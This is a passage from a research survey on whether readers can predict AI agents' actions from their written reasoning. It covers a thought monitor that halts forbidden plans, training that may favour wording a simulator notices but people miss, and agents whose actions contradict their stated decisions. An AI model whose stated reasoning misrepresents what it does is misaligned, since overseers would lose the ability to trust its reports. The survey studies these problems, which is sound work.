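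Making the explanation more fluent did not make up for whatever it lacked. But the experiment doesn't show that fluency itself does harm. The template repeats a whole sentence from the passage, while the rewriter had to be concise and may have left out words that GPT-5 mini needed. A cleaner test would keep every detail and change only the style.

Reasoning written before the answer helped most, which is encouraging for bottleneck text, since an agent also writes that before acting. But much of the benefit came from information about the passage. When GPT-5 mini received Llama 3's reasoning, its predictions improved by 24.0 points for Llama 3's answers and by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much, for the answers of the two models that had not written the reasoning.

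### Predicting without using the explanation

A language model used as a reader can often predict the target's answer by answering the question itself. For example, it can predict that a classifier will label an obviously favourable review "positive" whatever the explanation contains. This is the main objection to using language models as readers, and Poché and colleagues set it out in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*.

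The targets were programs that classify short texts, such as film reviews, news stories and biographies. The stand-in reader, a language model, always received a description of the task. Depending on the condition, it could also receive 20 example texts with the classifier's outputs, and explanations of how the classifier works. The explanations were lists of influential words, lists of concepts found inside the classifier, or reasons written by another language model. The stand-in then predicted the outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations for them. The classifier had mislabelled half of the texts, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 50 per cent on average.

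In several datasets, stand-in readers scored over 70 per cent from the task description alone. If c is their accuracy where the classifier was right and e is their accuracy where it was wrong, then

score = ½c + ½e.

Even if c is 100 per cent, e must be at least 40 per cent to give a score of 70 per cent. The stand-in readers therefore reproduced at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes before they had any information about the classifier, so a high score with an explanation does not prove that the explanation helped.

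On IMDB film reviews, the same habit lowered the score. Given only the task description, all four stand-in readers gave the true label more than 90 per cent of the time. They agreed with the classifier 45 to 53 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have if they had ignored the classifier.

Adding information changed few predictions. On average, any two conditions led to the same prediction 77 to 90 per cent of the time. For three of the four stand-in readers, concept-based explanations generally raised scores by one to three points, and written reasons did not reliably help. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations. Telling the stand-ins to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

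The quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference either. In a task about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", the dental degree. Another's only listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The language models standing in for human readers averaged 71.2 per cent with each method.

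The explanations may have added little to the information the stand-in already had, or the stand-in may have failed to use good information. Poché and colleagues write that their results fit the second possibility but do not establish that the explanations went unused. Explanations helped most in a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the problem directly was hard. The stand-in readers were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Larger models might use an explanation better, or might already have enough information that an explanation would add even less.

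Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" and "Class_2" stops the stand-in from simply choosing "surgeon", but Poché and colleagues show that this creates another shortcut. They tested an explanation that only names the predicted category, for example by linking Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". With the real names visible, it scored within 0.2 points of no explanation. With the names hidden, it scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and beat every serious method, because it revealed what the labels meant. It carried no information about how the classifier decides.

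### Which results the objection affects

The objection is most damaging to scores that don't compare predictions made with and without the explanation, such as Chen and colleagues' precision. It is less damaging to NSG, because a stand-in that ignores the explanation will make the same predictions either way, apart from chance, so its gain will be near zero. Mayne and colleagues found positive gains, so the explanations did affect the predictions. It is still uncertain whether they conveyed something about the target model or just about the problem, but the results with borrowed explanations suggest that it was mostly the problem.

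People can also predict from their knowledge of the world instead of from an explanation, and Madsen and colleagues point out that this is hard to prevent. But people and language models have different background knowledge, so an explanation can improve their predictions by different amounts. The instruction "build spearman" would help a language model with prior knowledge of the MiniRTS rules as little as it helps a human expert, so a test with that model would underestimate how much the instruction helps a newcomer.

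The controls described earlier, such as text by a different writer, also work with stand-in readers. Poché and colleagues also recommend adding an explanation that only reveals the hidden labels, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and reporting separate results for several stand-in readers. Averaging over stand-in readers is not enough, because they may share the same shortcut. In their study, three of the four gave the same prediction about 85 per cent of the time.

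None of these controls shows that the language model predicts as a person would. Testing that requires people to make predictions on a sample of the same items under the same rules. The comparison should cover both accuracy and gain, since a language model could match people's average accuracy and still respond quite differently to the text.

### Training text to suit a machine reader

If a stand-in reader can score explanations, developers can also use the score to train a model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a language model when its written reasoning allows another model, the simulator, to predict its answers. One version of the method uses planted hints:

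1. The researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The changed question is the same one without the hint.
2. The target model answers both versions.
3. The simulator reads the target's reasoning on the version with the hint and predicts its answer to the version without it.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the target rewrites its reasoning, for example to state that the hint influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a text from which the simulator predicts correctly.
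5. Training makes the successful text more likely and the unsuccessful text less likely. The cycle then repeats.

Leaving out a small constant that prevents numerical errors, the quantity that training minimises is

−R log p(good text and answer) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad text and answer)),

where p is the probability that the target model produces the text and answer. R is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

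The training lets a model keep following hints, for example by deferring to professors, as long as its reasoning makes this clear. The hints used in training changed the answers of one target, gpt-oss-120b, 35 per cent of the time, so the problem that Mayne and colleagues consider almost gone from the strongest models was still common in this one.

Hase and Potts report an improvement of about 35 points on these questions. Their measure is the square root of the product of two rates: how often the simulator detects that a hint changed the answer, and how often it correctly predicts that a hint did not. A model whose output never indicates that it used a hint would score close to zero, even if hints rarely changed its answers. The improvement did not extend to hints that argue *against* an answer.

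In the other version of the method, a language model writes varied follow-up questions, and the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The gain was probably smaller because a single sentence can reveal the influence of a hint, while the answers to many related questions depend on much more. Hase and Potts kept only the follow-up questions on which the target and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. This prevented the simulator from succeeding just by giving its own answer, the shortcut that Poché and colleagues describe.

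Text trained in this way could plausibly also help people. For example, a plain statement that the professor's opinion changed the answer is as clear to a person as to a simulator. But the reward depends only on the simulator's prediction, so training could favour wording that affects the simulator's prediction but that a person overlooks, such as a short phrase buried in a long passage, or words whose usual meaning has shifted. The reward also doesn't penalise material that confuses people if the simulator still predicts correctly.

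Researchers could test this by giving people and an unfamiliar language model texts from before and after training. If only the original simulator predicts better from the later texts, the text has adapted to that simulator. If the unfamiliar model also improves but people don't, the text has become easier for models in general to predict from. One reason to include people is that the readers in Hong and Roth's study often disagreed about what the same explanation implied.

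### Answering a question is not acting

Most of the target models in these studies answered one question at a time, often with only two possible answers. An agent in MiniRTS chooses among far more actions, and each choice affects what it faces next. In the search-and-rescue study, GPT-4 predicted an agent's behaviour, but only one move ahead. A gain in predicting single answers is therefore weak evidence of how well a reader could predict an agent's actions over a twenty-step plan, where an early surprise can make the rest of the forecast irrelevant.

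In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, the same model produced both the answer and the explanation, in varying order. A good score therefore means that the model's explanations are a useful guide to its own answers, not that a separate executor would follow them.

A language model standing in for a human reader may lack information about the agent's situation that a person would have. A patient's record fits in a short paragraph, so the stand-in can read everything the agent had. But a robot's next movement depends on what its cameras show, and a written summary may leave out a cup that blocks its arm. A person watching the robot would see the cup, so the stand-in's predictions from the summary alone would be worse than that person's. Testing with the stand-in would then overstate how much text that mentions the cup helps someone who can already see it.

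## Whether agents do what their text announces

Someone who understands an agent's text perfectly will still predict its actions wrongly when the agent doesn't do what the text says. A reader who believes the text will be right at most as often as the agent follows it. To do better, the reader has to work out when the agent is likely to depart from its text, using the situation or past experience with the agent.

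The rate of agreement between an agent's text and its actions depends on whether researchers measure the share of actions that were announced or the share of announcements that were carried out. Suppose an agent writes "pick up the key" 20 times and picks up a key 10 times, always after writing that it will. It announced 100 per cent of its pickups but carried out only 50 per cent of its announcements. The first figure is useful to a supervisor who wants no unannounced actions, and the second to a reader predicting the agent's next action from an announcement.

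### Announced actions in a grid world

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent to write a thought at every step and then act on it. The agent moves through BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. It sees only the 7-by-7 block of cells in front of it, and it can turn left or right, go forward, pick up or drop an object, or operate a door. One mission is to put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key.

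The instructor, which Hu and Clune call the thought generator, takes in the mission, the observations so far and its own earlier thoughts. It writes a thought such as "open red door to explore". The executor, or action generator, takes in the mission, the observations and the current thought, and chooses an action, so the bottleneck is leaky. Training minimises the sum, over all time steps t, of

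−α log p(thoughtₜ | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log p(actionₜ | mission, observations, thoughtₜ).

The left-hand term penalizes the agent for departing from the demonstrator's thoughts, and the right-hand term penalizes it for departing from the demonstrator's actions. The weight on the thought term, α, was 2 in the experiments. Neither term directly rewards the agent for matching its own actions to its own thoughts, so any agreement between the two has to come from the demonstrations.

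In these demonstrations, thoughts and actions nearly always agreed because the same plan produced both. Hu and Clune used a hand-coded program that solves BabyAI missions and translated its internal plan into English at each step of a million demonstrations. To make the data more realistic, they gave each step a 1 per cent chance of adding a random thought and one to six random actions, so this noise made up only about 3 per cent of the steps. They hope eventually to use videos of people thinking aloud, but human commentary would presumably match the actions much less closely.

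Their measure of agreement is the *Future Action Declaration Score*:

score = (non-navigation actions that the agent announced beforehand) / (all its non-navigation actions)

The score was nearly perfect on missions like those in training and on much harder ones. Training missions took about 84 steps to solve on average, while the longest test missions took more than 425. On the hardest missions, the agent failed mainly because its plans were poor. When Hu and Clune replaced its thoughts with the solver's, it succeeded nearly every time, which also shows that the executor uses the thoughts.

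The score leaves out navigation, which is most of what the agent does. In a 213-step demonstration that Hu and Clune print, only about 11 steps appear to be pickups, drops or door operations. The rest are turns and moves forward. To predict these, a reader would have to work out the route.

The score also leaves out announcements that the agent never acts on. An early version of the agent got stuck on the thought of picking up a blue box until the episode ran out of steps. An episode like this can't lower the score, because there is no pickup to count. An agent that announced every possible action at every step would score 100 per cent. The score shows that the thoughts contained the information, but no person read them to make a forecast, so it doesn't show whether a reader could use it.

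Hu and Clune also used the thoughts to stop the agent before it did something forbidden. In three tests, they forbade it to touch red items, to pick up balls, or to pick up the object its mission required. A monitor halted the agent whenever a thought contained a forbidden plan, which prevented almost all of the forbidden behaviour. The result confirms that the agent almost always announced such actions in its thoughts. It doesn't show how many of the halts were necessary, because the agent might have abandoned some of those plans if it hadn't been halted.

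### A poker player's decision and its reasons

Language-model agents often write several sentences of reasoning, state a decision, and then act. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separates two possible failures: the decision may not follow from the reasoning, or the action may not follow from the decision. The agents in the study played Texas Hold'em poker against each other in a simulator, with 200 hands for each of three models.

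Wang first compared the agent's stated decision with its action, using two methods to identify the decision. One method searched the agent's prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. By this method, the action contradicted the decision in 26.4 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The other method used a line on which the agent had to write "DECISION:" followed by fold, check, call or raise. With this line, the rates fell to 0.7 and 1.8 per cent, and the rate for a third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, was 1.4 per cent.

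The higher figures came mostly from the search method. A simple search can pick the wrong action when a player mentions two, for example by writing that calling is possible but raising is stronger. A person would usually understand such a sentence, so 22 to 26 per cent is not an estimate of how often human readers would be wrong.

The low figures also need careful interpretation. The agent writes the decision line just before the action, in the same reply and nearly the same words, so it has little chance to do something different, whereas a MiniRTS executor has to act on an instruction for about a minute. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate also covers only the 62 per cent of its replies that included the decision line.

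To test the reasoning, Wang had agents write down the numbers behind each decision. *Equity* is the player's estimated chance of winning the pot. *Pot odds* are the cost of staying in, divided by the pot after the player has paid. If the pot is 15 chips and it costs 10 to stay in, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.4. The agent also had to restate a rule:

- fold if equity is below the pot odds
- raise if equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05
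- otherwise call.

In one poker hand, Haiku gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. Its equity was well above the 0.217 threshold for raising, but it called, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents.

In 38 per cent of its decisions, Haiku departed from the reference action, which is the action the same rule gives when equity is estimated by simulation. Wang could classify 653 of these errors. In 38 per cent of them the agent's equity estimate was badly off, and 29 per cent were close calls. The remaining 33 per cent, or 218 decisions, were misapplications like the one above, in which the numbers and the rule were sound but the decision didn't follow from them.

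This makes the decision line far more useful to a reader than the reasons. Someone who stopped before that line and applied Haiku's rule to Haiku's numbers would have been wrong in at least 218 of the 1,928 fully readable replies (11 per cent), compared with about 1 per cent for someone who read the line. As with the locked door, the reasons matter more for predicting what Haiku would have done in different circumstances.

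A reader could partly correct for Haiku's misapplications, because in all but one of the 218 the agent checked, called or folded when it should have raised. Wang argues that a model unable to compare the numbers would be too cautious about as often as too aggressive. That argument is weaker if the rule usually called for a raise, because a player can depart from a raise only by being more cautious. The size of the errors is better evidence that they weren't slips of arithmetic, since the stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by an average of 0.19.

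The wording of the instructions affected how closely the agent followed its rule. When Wang told some of the Haiku players to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions, and 96.4 per cent of the remaining ones were still cautious. Under the original instructions, DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1 per cent of its readable replies. Experience with one model may therefore be a poor guide to how closely another follows its own reasons.

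Knowing the agent's instructions was not enough to predict its actions either. When Wang put the rule in the prompt but asked for no visible reasoning, Haiku matched the reference action 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent when the prompt only asked it to play well.

### When the instructor and executor see different boards

An executor can try to follow an instruction and still do something else because it has misread the situation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents made of two language models, a planner (the instructor) that writes subgoals and an actor (the executor) that carries them out. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, and MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds that includes BabyAI.

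In one Sokoban game, the executor thought a box was one column further right than it was. It pushed right twice, which made the puzzle impossible to solve, when it should have moved right and then up. A person who saw the true board and read the subgoal would probably have predicted the correct moves.

Li and colleagues had each model report the relevant facts about the board in a form with fixed fields and fixed possible answers. Neither model saw the other's form. When both had looked at the same board, a program compared the forms and recorded a *planner–actor state mismatch* if any field differed.

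At least one mismatch occurred in 85 per cent of the failed runs analysed. In 31.1 per cent of failed runs, the executor did not pursue its subgoal at some point. A run can count towards both figures. Among runs in which a language model judged that the executor had pursued every subgoal, 82.9 per cent still contained a mismatch. A reader might therefore correctly predict what the executor will try to achieve and still get its moves wrong.

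The 85 per cent figure does not show that mismatches caused the failures, because mismatches were common in general. When Claude Opus 5 played both roles from screenshots, the two reports differed at 26.5 per cent of handovers. At that rate, if handovers were independent, a run with six of them would have an 84 per cent chance of containing at least one mismatch, whether or not it failed. Some of the mismatches also came from misreading the screenshots. When Li and colleagues gave the models a written description of the board instead, the rate for Opus 5 fell to 9.6 per cent.

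Their controlled tests are better evidence of a causal effect. They kept the board, the subgoal and the executor the same and changed only the extra information the executor received. When something blocked the way to the subgoal, the right response was to hand control back to the instructor. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 0.4 per cent of the time without extra information and 94.5 per cent of the time with the relevant facts. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Without the relevant facts, a reader who saw the obstacle and expected the executor to hand control back would almost always have been wrong.

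Giving both models the true state of the board also helped. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the instructor and the related model GPT-5.6 Terra as the executor, mismatches fell from 61.9 to 7.3 per cent and success rose from 47.2 to 84.1 per cent. Because both models received the same, correct information, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from their agreeing and how much from their being right.

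Li and colleagues also tested a method that adds no outside facts. When the forms conflict, the program shows both models the disputed fields, and the models look again and discuss them before the game continues. This raised the success rate in MiniGrid from 38.6 to 54.4 per cent for the same pair of models. But on tasks in ordinary desktop software, the gain over the better of two standard methods was at most 1 percentage point.

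The forms might also help a human reader predict the executor's actions, though Li and colleagues did not test this. If the executor's form lists the box in the wrong column, the reader can predict a wrong push that they would have no reason to expect from the subgoal alone.

### Robot arms that pick up the wrong thing

A robot's executor has to turn a few words into a long series of movements. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated robot arm that lists the steps of a task, marks those it has completed, and writes what to do next. On familiar tasks, its written plans were always correct, and most failures happened because its movements did not follow them. In one case, it planned to pick up the soup but grasped the cream cheese.

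Wu and colleagues found that they could reduce such failures without changing the plan or retraining the model:

1. The robot writes its next step.
2. The model generates ten different series of movements for that step.
3. A simulator works out how each would end.
4. A vision-language model checks whether the result fulfils the written step.
5. The robot carries out the first series that passes.

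They report that this improved success on familiar tasks by 8 per cent, to between 94 and 97 per cent. When they changed the camera angle and background, success was only 45 per cent, but still more than 17 points above the next-best method.

The gains imply that the same text in the same scene could lead to different outcomes, depending on which movements the model happened to generate, and a reader can't predict those movements. Choosing among candidate movements makes the text a better guide, as long as at least one candidate matches the text. The method also requires simulating the outcome, which is much harder for a real kitchen. Wu and colleagues measured success on whole tasks rather than the share of steps the robot carried out as written, so that share was probably higher than these figures.

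Some failures are systematic. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* describes a system whose upper level repeatedly issued the command "grasp the screw". The lower level grasped some other object every time because it did not recognise the screw. Someone reading the commands would be wrong about the object at first but could soon learn to expect the mistake. The paper suggests that a command such as "move up and left" would probably work better. A reader would also learn more about the movement from such a command, but less about its purpose.

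Timing can also weaken the link between an agent's text and its movement. *Fast ECoT* (2025) speeds up robots that reason in words by reusing earlier thoughts. The paper measures how much a robot's action changes when its reasoning is cut short at different points. In a version where reasoning and movement are not synchronized, the actions generally depended less on the later reasoning, probably because of the time lag. A person reading that robot's latest thought may therefore be reading about an earlier moment.

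### Cars that announce a manoeuvre

The most detailed measurements come from driving models, which write an explanation and then output a path for the car. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained several versions of a model that describes the scene, gives a reason for its next move, names a manoeuvre such as "yield", and produces a path. They checked each link between these parts separately on about 20,000 driving situations recorded in Germany. The table shows how often the two linked parts agreed, as a percentage of cases, for five of the versions.

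| How the model learned | Reason and manoeuvre | Manoeuvre and path | Reason and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Reward for accurate paths | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Reward for reasoning that predicts the final answer | 95.2 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| Reward for agreement between the parts | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

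In driving, the stated manoeuvre nearly always followed from the reason, but the path often failed to carry it out. In poker, the mismatch was mainly between the reason and the stated action. The difference is probably largely because a poker agent only has to repeat one of four words, while a driving model has to turn a word into a series of positions on a road.

The version trained to write reasoning that predicts the final answer had the lowest agreement between manoeuvre and path, below the version trained by imitation alone. Training text to be predictive may therefore not make it match what the agent does. One possible explanation is that text can help a network predict the answer without keeping its ordinary meaning.

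The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro made these judgements. It agreed with the majority of four human judges on 83 of 94 examples of the link between manoeuvre and path, so its errors could account for a fair share of the remaining disagreement. For the version in the last row of the table, the reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's labels. Because Gemini also judged the result, some of the improvement may reflect the way Gemini judges.

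Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards into 66 scenes. After they added a cyclist, the version rewarded for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, but its path sped up. Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The version rewarded for agreement responded properly in both words and path 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo did, but that is a difference of about five scenes (7.6%) against three (4.6%).

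In *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), people judged whether the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 carried out the manoeuvres it stated. Yu and colleagues collected 150 of its explanations, each with the 6.4-second path that followed, and set aside 50 that misdescribed the scene, proposed something unsafe or made no sense. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the other 100. They chose the scenes to cover many kinds of situation, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary driving.

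Of the 26 paths that did not match the text, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. The numbers are small, but a passenger who trusted the text may be most likely to be wrong when the path is unsafe and a correct forecast matters most.

Agreement is also hard to measure automatically, as Yu and colleagues' checks show. In raw coordinates, following a bend can look like changing lanes. The checks were scored by F1, which combines the share of mismatches a check finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect check. Four language models used as checks scored 0.56 to 0.62 from the coordinates alone and 0.65 to 0.82 when they also received the car's position relative to its lane.

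### Agreement without dependence

Like the MiniRTS executor that trains spearmen whenever it sees cavalry, a driving model may match its text without depending on it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested for influence by editing the text of four driving models while keeping the scene the same. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right". Since a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted its reaction to a paraphrase:

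effect of meaning = (change in path after the edit) − (change in path after a paraphrase)

The effects were small compared with the effect of blanking out the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car without its cameras has lost most of what it needs to drive, and a small change in the path could still matter on a narrow road. Other studies disagree about particular models. Yu and colleagues cite VLADriveBench, which found that reasoning affects actions in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in another model, ORION. ORION's path planner receives a numerical signal instead of the written text, so its text isn't bottleneck text.

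A reader most needs to know whether the text influences the path when the text and the scene call for different actions. In those cases, if the path depends mainly on the scene, the reader should use the scene rather than the text to predict it.

*Commit2Drive* (2026) tries to train a driving planner so that its path depends on the stated decision. Many scenes allow more than one acceptable manoeuvre, such as staying behind a slow car or overtaking it. The method trains the planner to carry out each acceptable decision in the same scene, so the planner can't learn the right path from the scene alone. The paper reports far fewer contradictions between decision and path. This training could counter the tendency Ai and colleagues described in robots, where the executor ignores its text and repeats a habit.

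## When training changes what the words mean

An agent's actions can differ from its text in a completely consistent way, like the executor in the earlier example that trains a swordman whenever it reads "create spearman". *Semantic drift* is a change during training that leaves an agent using words in ways that no longer match their ordinary meaning. It can happen when training rewards the result of an action and ignores the words that led to it, even without deception or a programming error.

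### How a reward can reverse two words

Jacob and colleagues derive drift from the signalling game described earlier, in which the executor sees only the instructor's message and not the shape. Triangles and squares are equally common. The pair earns a reward of 1 for pushing red after a triangle or blue after a square, and nothing otherwise. Two numbers describe how the pair behaves:

- θ_I is the probability that the instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square.
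- θ_E is the probability that the executor pushes the button that the message names.

The pair pushes the right button if both parts use the words in the ordinary way, or if neither does, because the two errors cancel out. The expected reward is therefore

J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

Training changes each number in the direction that increases J, at a rate given by the gradients

∂J/∂θ_I = 2θ_E − 1 and ∂J/∂θ_E = 2θ_I − 1.

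(Jacob and colleagues print both at half this size, which affects the speed of learning but not the outcome.) The instructor moves towards ordinary usage if the executor follows the words more than half the time. The executor moves towards ordinary usage if the instructor sends the right message more than half the time. If one number is above a half and the other below, they pull in opposite directions, and adding and subtracting the gradients shows which one wins:

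rate of change of (θ_I + θ_E − 1) = 2(θ_I + θ_E − 1)

rate of change of (θ_I − θ_E) = −2(θ_I − θ_E).

The difference between the two numbers shrinks, while their sum moves away from 1 faster and faster. If the sum starts above 1, both numbers end at 1 and the words keep their meanings. If it starts below 1, both end at 0 and the words swap meanings. The second case is Jacob and colleagues' Proposition 1.

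Suppose the executor starts with a fair grasp of English, so θ_E is 0.6, but the instructor usually sends the wrong message, so θ_I is 0.3. The sum is 0.9, so the words will swap meanings. The table shows the pair's progress through training. The last two columns give the accuracy of two people who predict the button from the message alone. One takes the words literally, and the other has watched enough rounds to know how the executor currently uses them.

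| Stage of training | θ_I | θ_E | Reward | Literal reader right (%) | Experienced reader right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 60 | 60 |
| Executor at random | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| Later | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 31 | 69 |
| Later still | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 15 | 85 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

The reward rises throughout, so an engineer who monitors only the reward sees nothing but improvement. The instructor starts to learn the ordinary usage, and θ_I rises from 0.30 to 0.33. But the executor is closer to 0.5 than the instructor, so it crosses 0.5 first, and θ_I then starts to fall.

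If an instructor picks messages at random, its θ_I is exactly 0.5, and any executor that starts above 0.5 keeps the ordinary meanings. Drift in this game therefore requires an instructor that starts worse than chance. An instructor could start that way even if it understands English perfectly, for example if it learned from people who thought that triangles called for blue. The reward is the same whether training corrects that mistaken strategy or changes what "blue" means.

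### A wrong forecast from informative text

At the end of training, the literal reader is wrong every time, but the message still determines the button. A reader who gets feedback can learn to invert the code and reach 100 per cent accuracy. Poor literal prediction therefore doesn't show that the text is uninformative. In this game, a score of 0 per cent is a sign of very informative text, while 50 per cent means the message carries no information about the button. An experimenter can distinguish uninformative text from a code that readers haven't learned by testing people before and after they have seen some outcomes.

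A reader can learn a code with two messages in one or two rounds. It would take much longer to learn the 500 instructions of MiniRTS, some of which may have changed meaning while others have not. The reader would also have to start again if the agent continued to train.

People who can also see the shape can ignore the message and predict that the agent will press the rewarded button. They are right 46 per cent of the time at the start of training and 100 per cent at the end. If they then switch to believing the trained agent's text literally, their accuracy falls to zero, a prediction gain of −100 points. If they know the code, the gain is zero because their predictions were already correct. In the toy game, drift therefore does most harm to readers who trust the text over the shape.

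### One executor with several instructors

Jacob and colleagues propose training one executor with several instructors, each playing a different task. In their two-task version of the signalling game, the second task reverses the rewards, so a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Both instructors start with the same θ_I.

With the starting values above, both instructors send "push red" for a triangle 30 per cent of the time, so the first instructor usually sends the wrong message for its task and the second usually sends the right one. If the executor swapped the words, the first pair would earn more and the second would earn less, and at the start these effects cancel exactly. Because the executor follows the words 60 per cent of the time, training moves both instructors towards the right messages for their tasks. As they improve, the executor earns more in both tasks by following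 the words, so θ_E rises from 0.6 to 1, and a literal reader's accuracy rises with it.

Proposition 2 generalises this. If θ_E starts above a half and the instructors start out identical, the words keep their meanings, however poor the instructors are. If the instructors start out different, the meanings can drift. For example, if the second instructor instead sent "push red" for a triangle 70 per cent of the time, both instructors would usually be wrong in their own tasks, both would push the executor towards swapping the words, and the meanings would drift under the same equations. Jacob and colleagues also note that their agents, with one number each, have a built-in assumption that different messages lead to different actions.

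### Drift in MiniRTS

They then tested the idea in MiniRTS. They took an instructor and an executor that imitated the human players and trained both further by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The instructor still chose from the 500 human sentences, so the grammar could not deteriorate and only the use of the sentences could change.

In *joint* training, one instructor and one executor learned together under the original rules. In *multitask* training, one executor learned with three instructors, one for the original rules and two for variants that changed which soldiers were strong against which. Each trained executor then played with the instructor that imitates people and had received no reinforcement training. If training had changed what the words meant to the executor, it should respond to this instructor's orders with the wrong actions and lose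 games. After the standard amount of training, the joint executor won 48.4 per cent of games with this instructor, and the multitask executor 60.7 per cent.

This comparison partly reflects skill, since the multitask executor also won more with its own instructor. It had played three times as many games in total, because Jacob and colleagues fixed the amount of training per set of rules. They repeated the experiment with three times as much training, which allows a fairer comparison.

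| Executor | Games in training | Wins with its own instructor (%) | Wins with the imitating instructor (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 15,000 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 17.3 |
| Joint, longer training | 45,000 | 86.9 | 59.2 | 27.7 |
| Multitask | 45,000 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 15.8 |
| Multitask, longer training | 135,000 | 90.6 | 67.2 | 23.4 |

The two middle rows have the same number of games. The joint pair was about 10 points better with its own instructor, but that advantage disappeared when it had to respond to human usage. Much of what the joint pair had learned evidently worked only within that pair. However, the reinforcement-trained instructors had also learned better strategy than the imitating one, which accounts for some of each drop, so the drops probably overstate how much the meanings drifted.

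Drift was also far from complete. Before reinforcement training, the imitating instructor and executor won only 30.3 per cent of games together, and every trained executor did better than that with the same instructor. The instructions also still mattered. Under one variant of the rules, the multitask executor won 88.3 per cent of games with an instructor trained for that variant and 33.2 per cent with a random instructor.

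### Which words drifted

A more direct test compares the unit named in an instruction with the unit the executor trains. Jacob and colleagues gave each executor randomly chosen instructions. They kept the cases where the instruction contained a verb such as "build" or "train" and the name of a unit, and where the executor trained some unit. For each unit named, they calculated how often the executor trained each possible unit. The proportions for units other than the one named, added up across all named units, came to 2.98 for the joint executor and 1.98 for the multitask one.

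Each kind of unit named adds at most 1 to this sum, so with six or seven kinds, the joint executor would have trained the wrong unit for roughly 43 to 50 per cent of orders, averaged over kinds, and the multitask executor for roughly 28 to 33 per cent. Some of these errors are not drift, because the instructions were random and some would have made little sense at that moment. Hu and colleagues had also found that even the imitating executor sometimes ignored its instructions. Jacob and colleagues give no matching sum for the executor before reinforcement training, so only the difference between the two trained executors clearly reflects the method of training.

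Some words shifted more than others. "Swordman" moved towards meaning "spearman", and Jacob and colleagues suggest this is because spearmen are slightly stronger overall. An executor that creates a spearman when told to "create swordman" wins slightly more games, so training reinforces the error. As in the toy game, training corrected a strategic mistake in the order by changing what the word meant.

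Unlike in a swap, the two orders become synonyms if "swordman" comes to mean "spearman" while "spearman" keeps its meaning. A reader with experience of the agent can still predict a spearman after either order, but a newcomer will be wrong about "swordman". A few drifted words like this could easily go unnoticed in an average over all instructions.

### How close the pairing test comes to a human reader

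The imitating instructor uses words roughly as the human players did, and human usage is also what a literal reader relies on. An executor that has drifted away from it will disappoint both. The pairing test is therefore one of the closest available substitutes for asking people what an instruction will lead to. But there are three important differences:

- **It measures wins, not forecasts.** If the executor builds a spearman when told to build a swordman and wins the game, the test counts a success. A reader who predicted a swordman was wrong.
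- **The instructor gives orders and never interprets any.** A human reader has to interpret the messages of the agent's own instructor, which may use sentences in situations where the human players rarely used them.
- **The instructor can't adapt.** A person who sees spearmen appear after "create swordman" can revise the next forecast, and can also use the map.

A prediction test on the reinforcement-trained pairs would directly measure how well readers predict actions. The table of orders and results suggests that literal readers would predict the joint executor's actions less accurately, but it doesn't show how quickly they would learn its usage.

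### Tying words to pictures

Training with several instructors protects the distinctions that the tasks require, but gives less protection to those that no task needs. If spearmen were better than swordmen under every set of rules, merging the two words would not hurt performance. Other methods tie the words to something outside the game.

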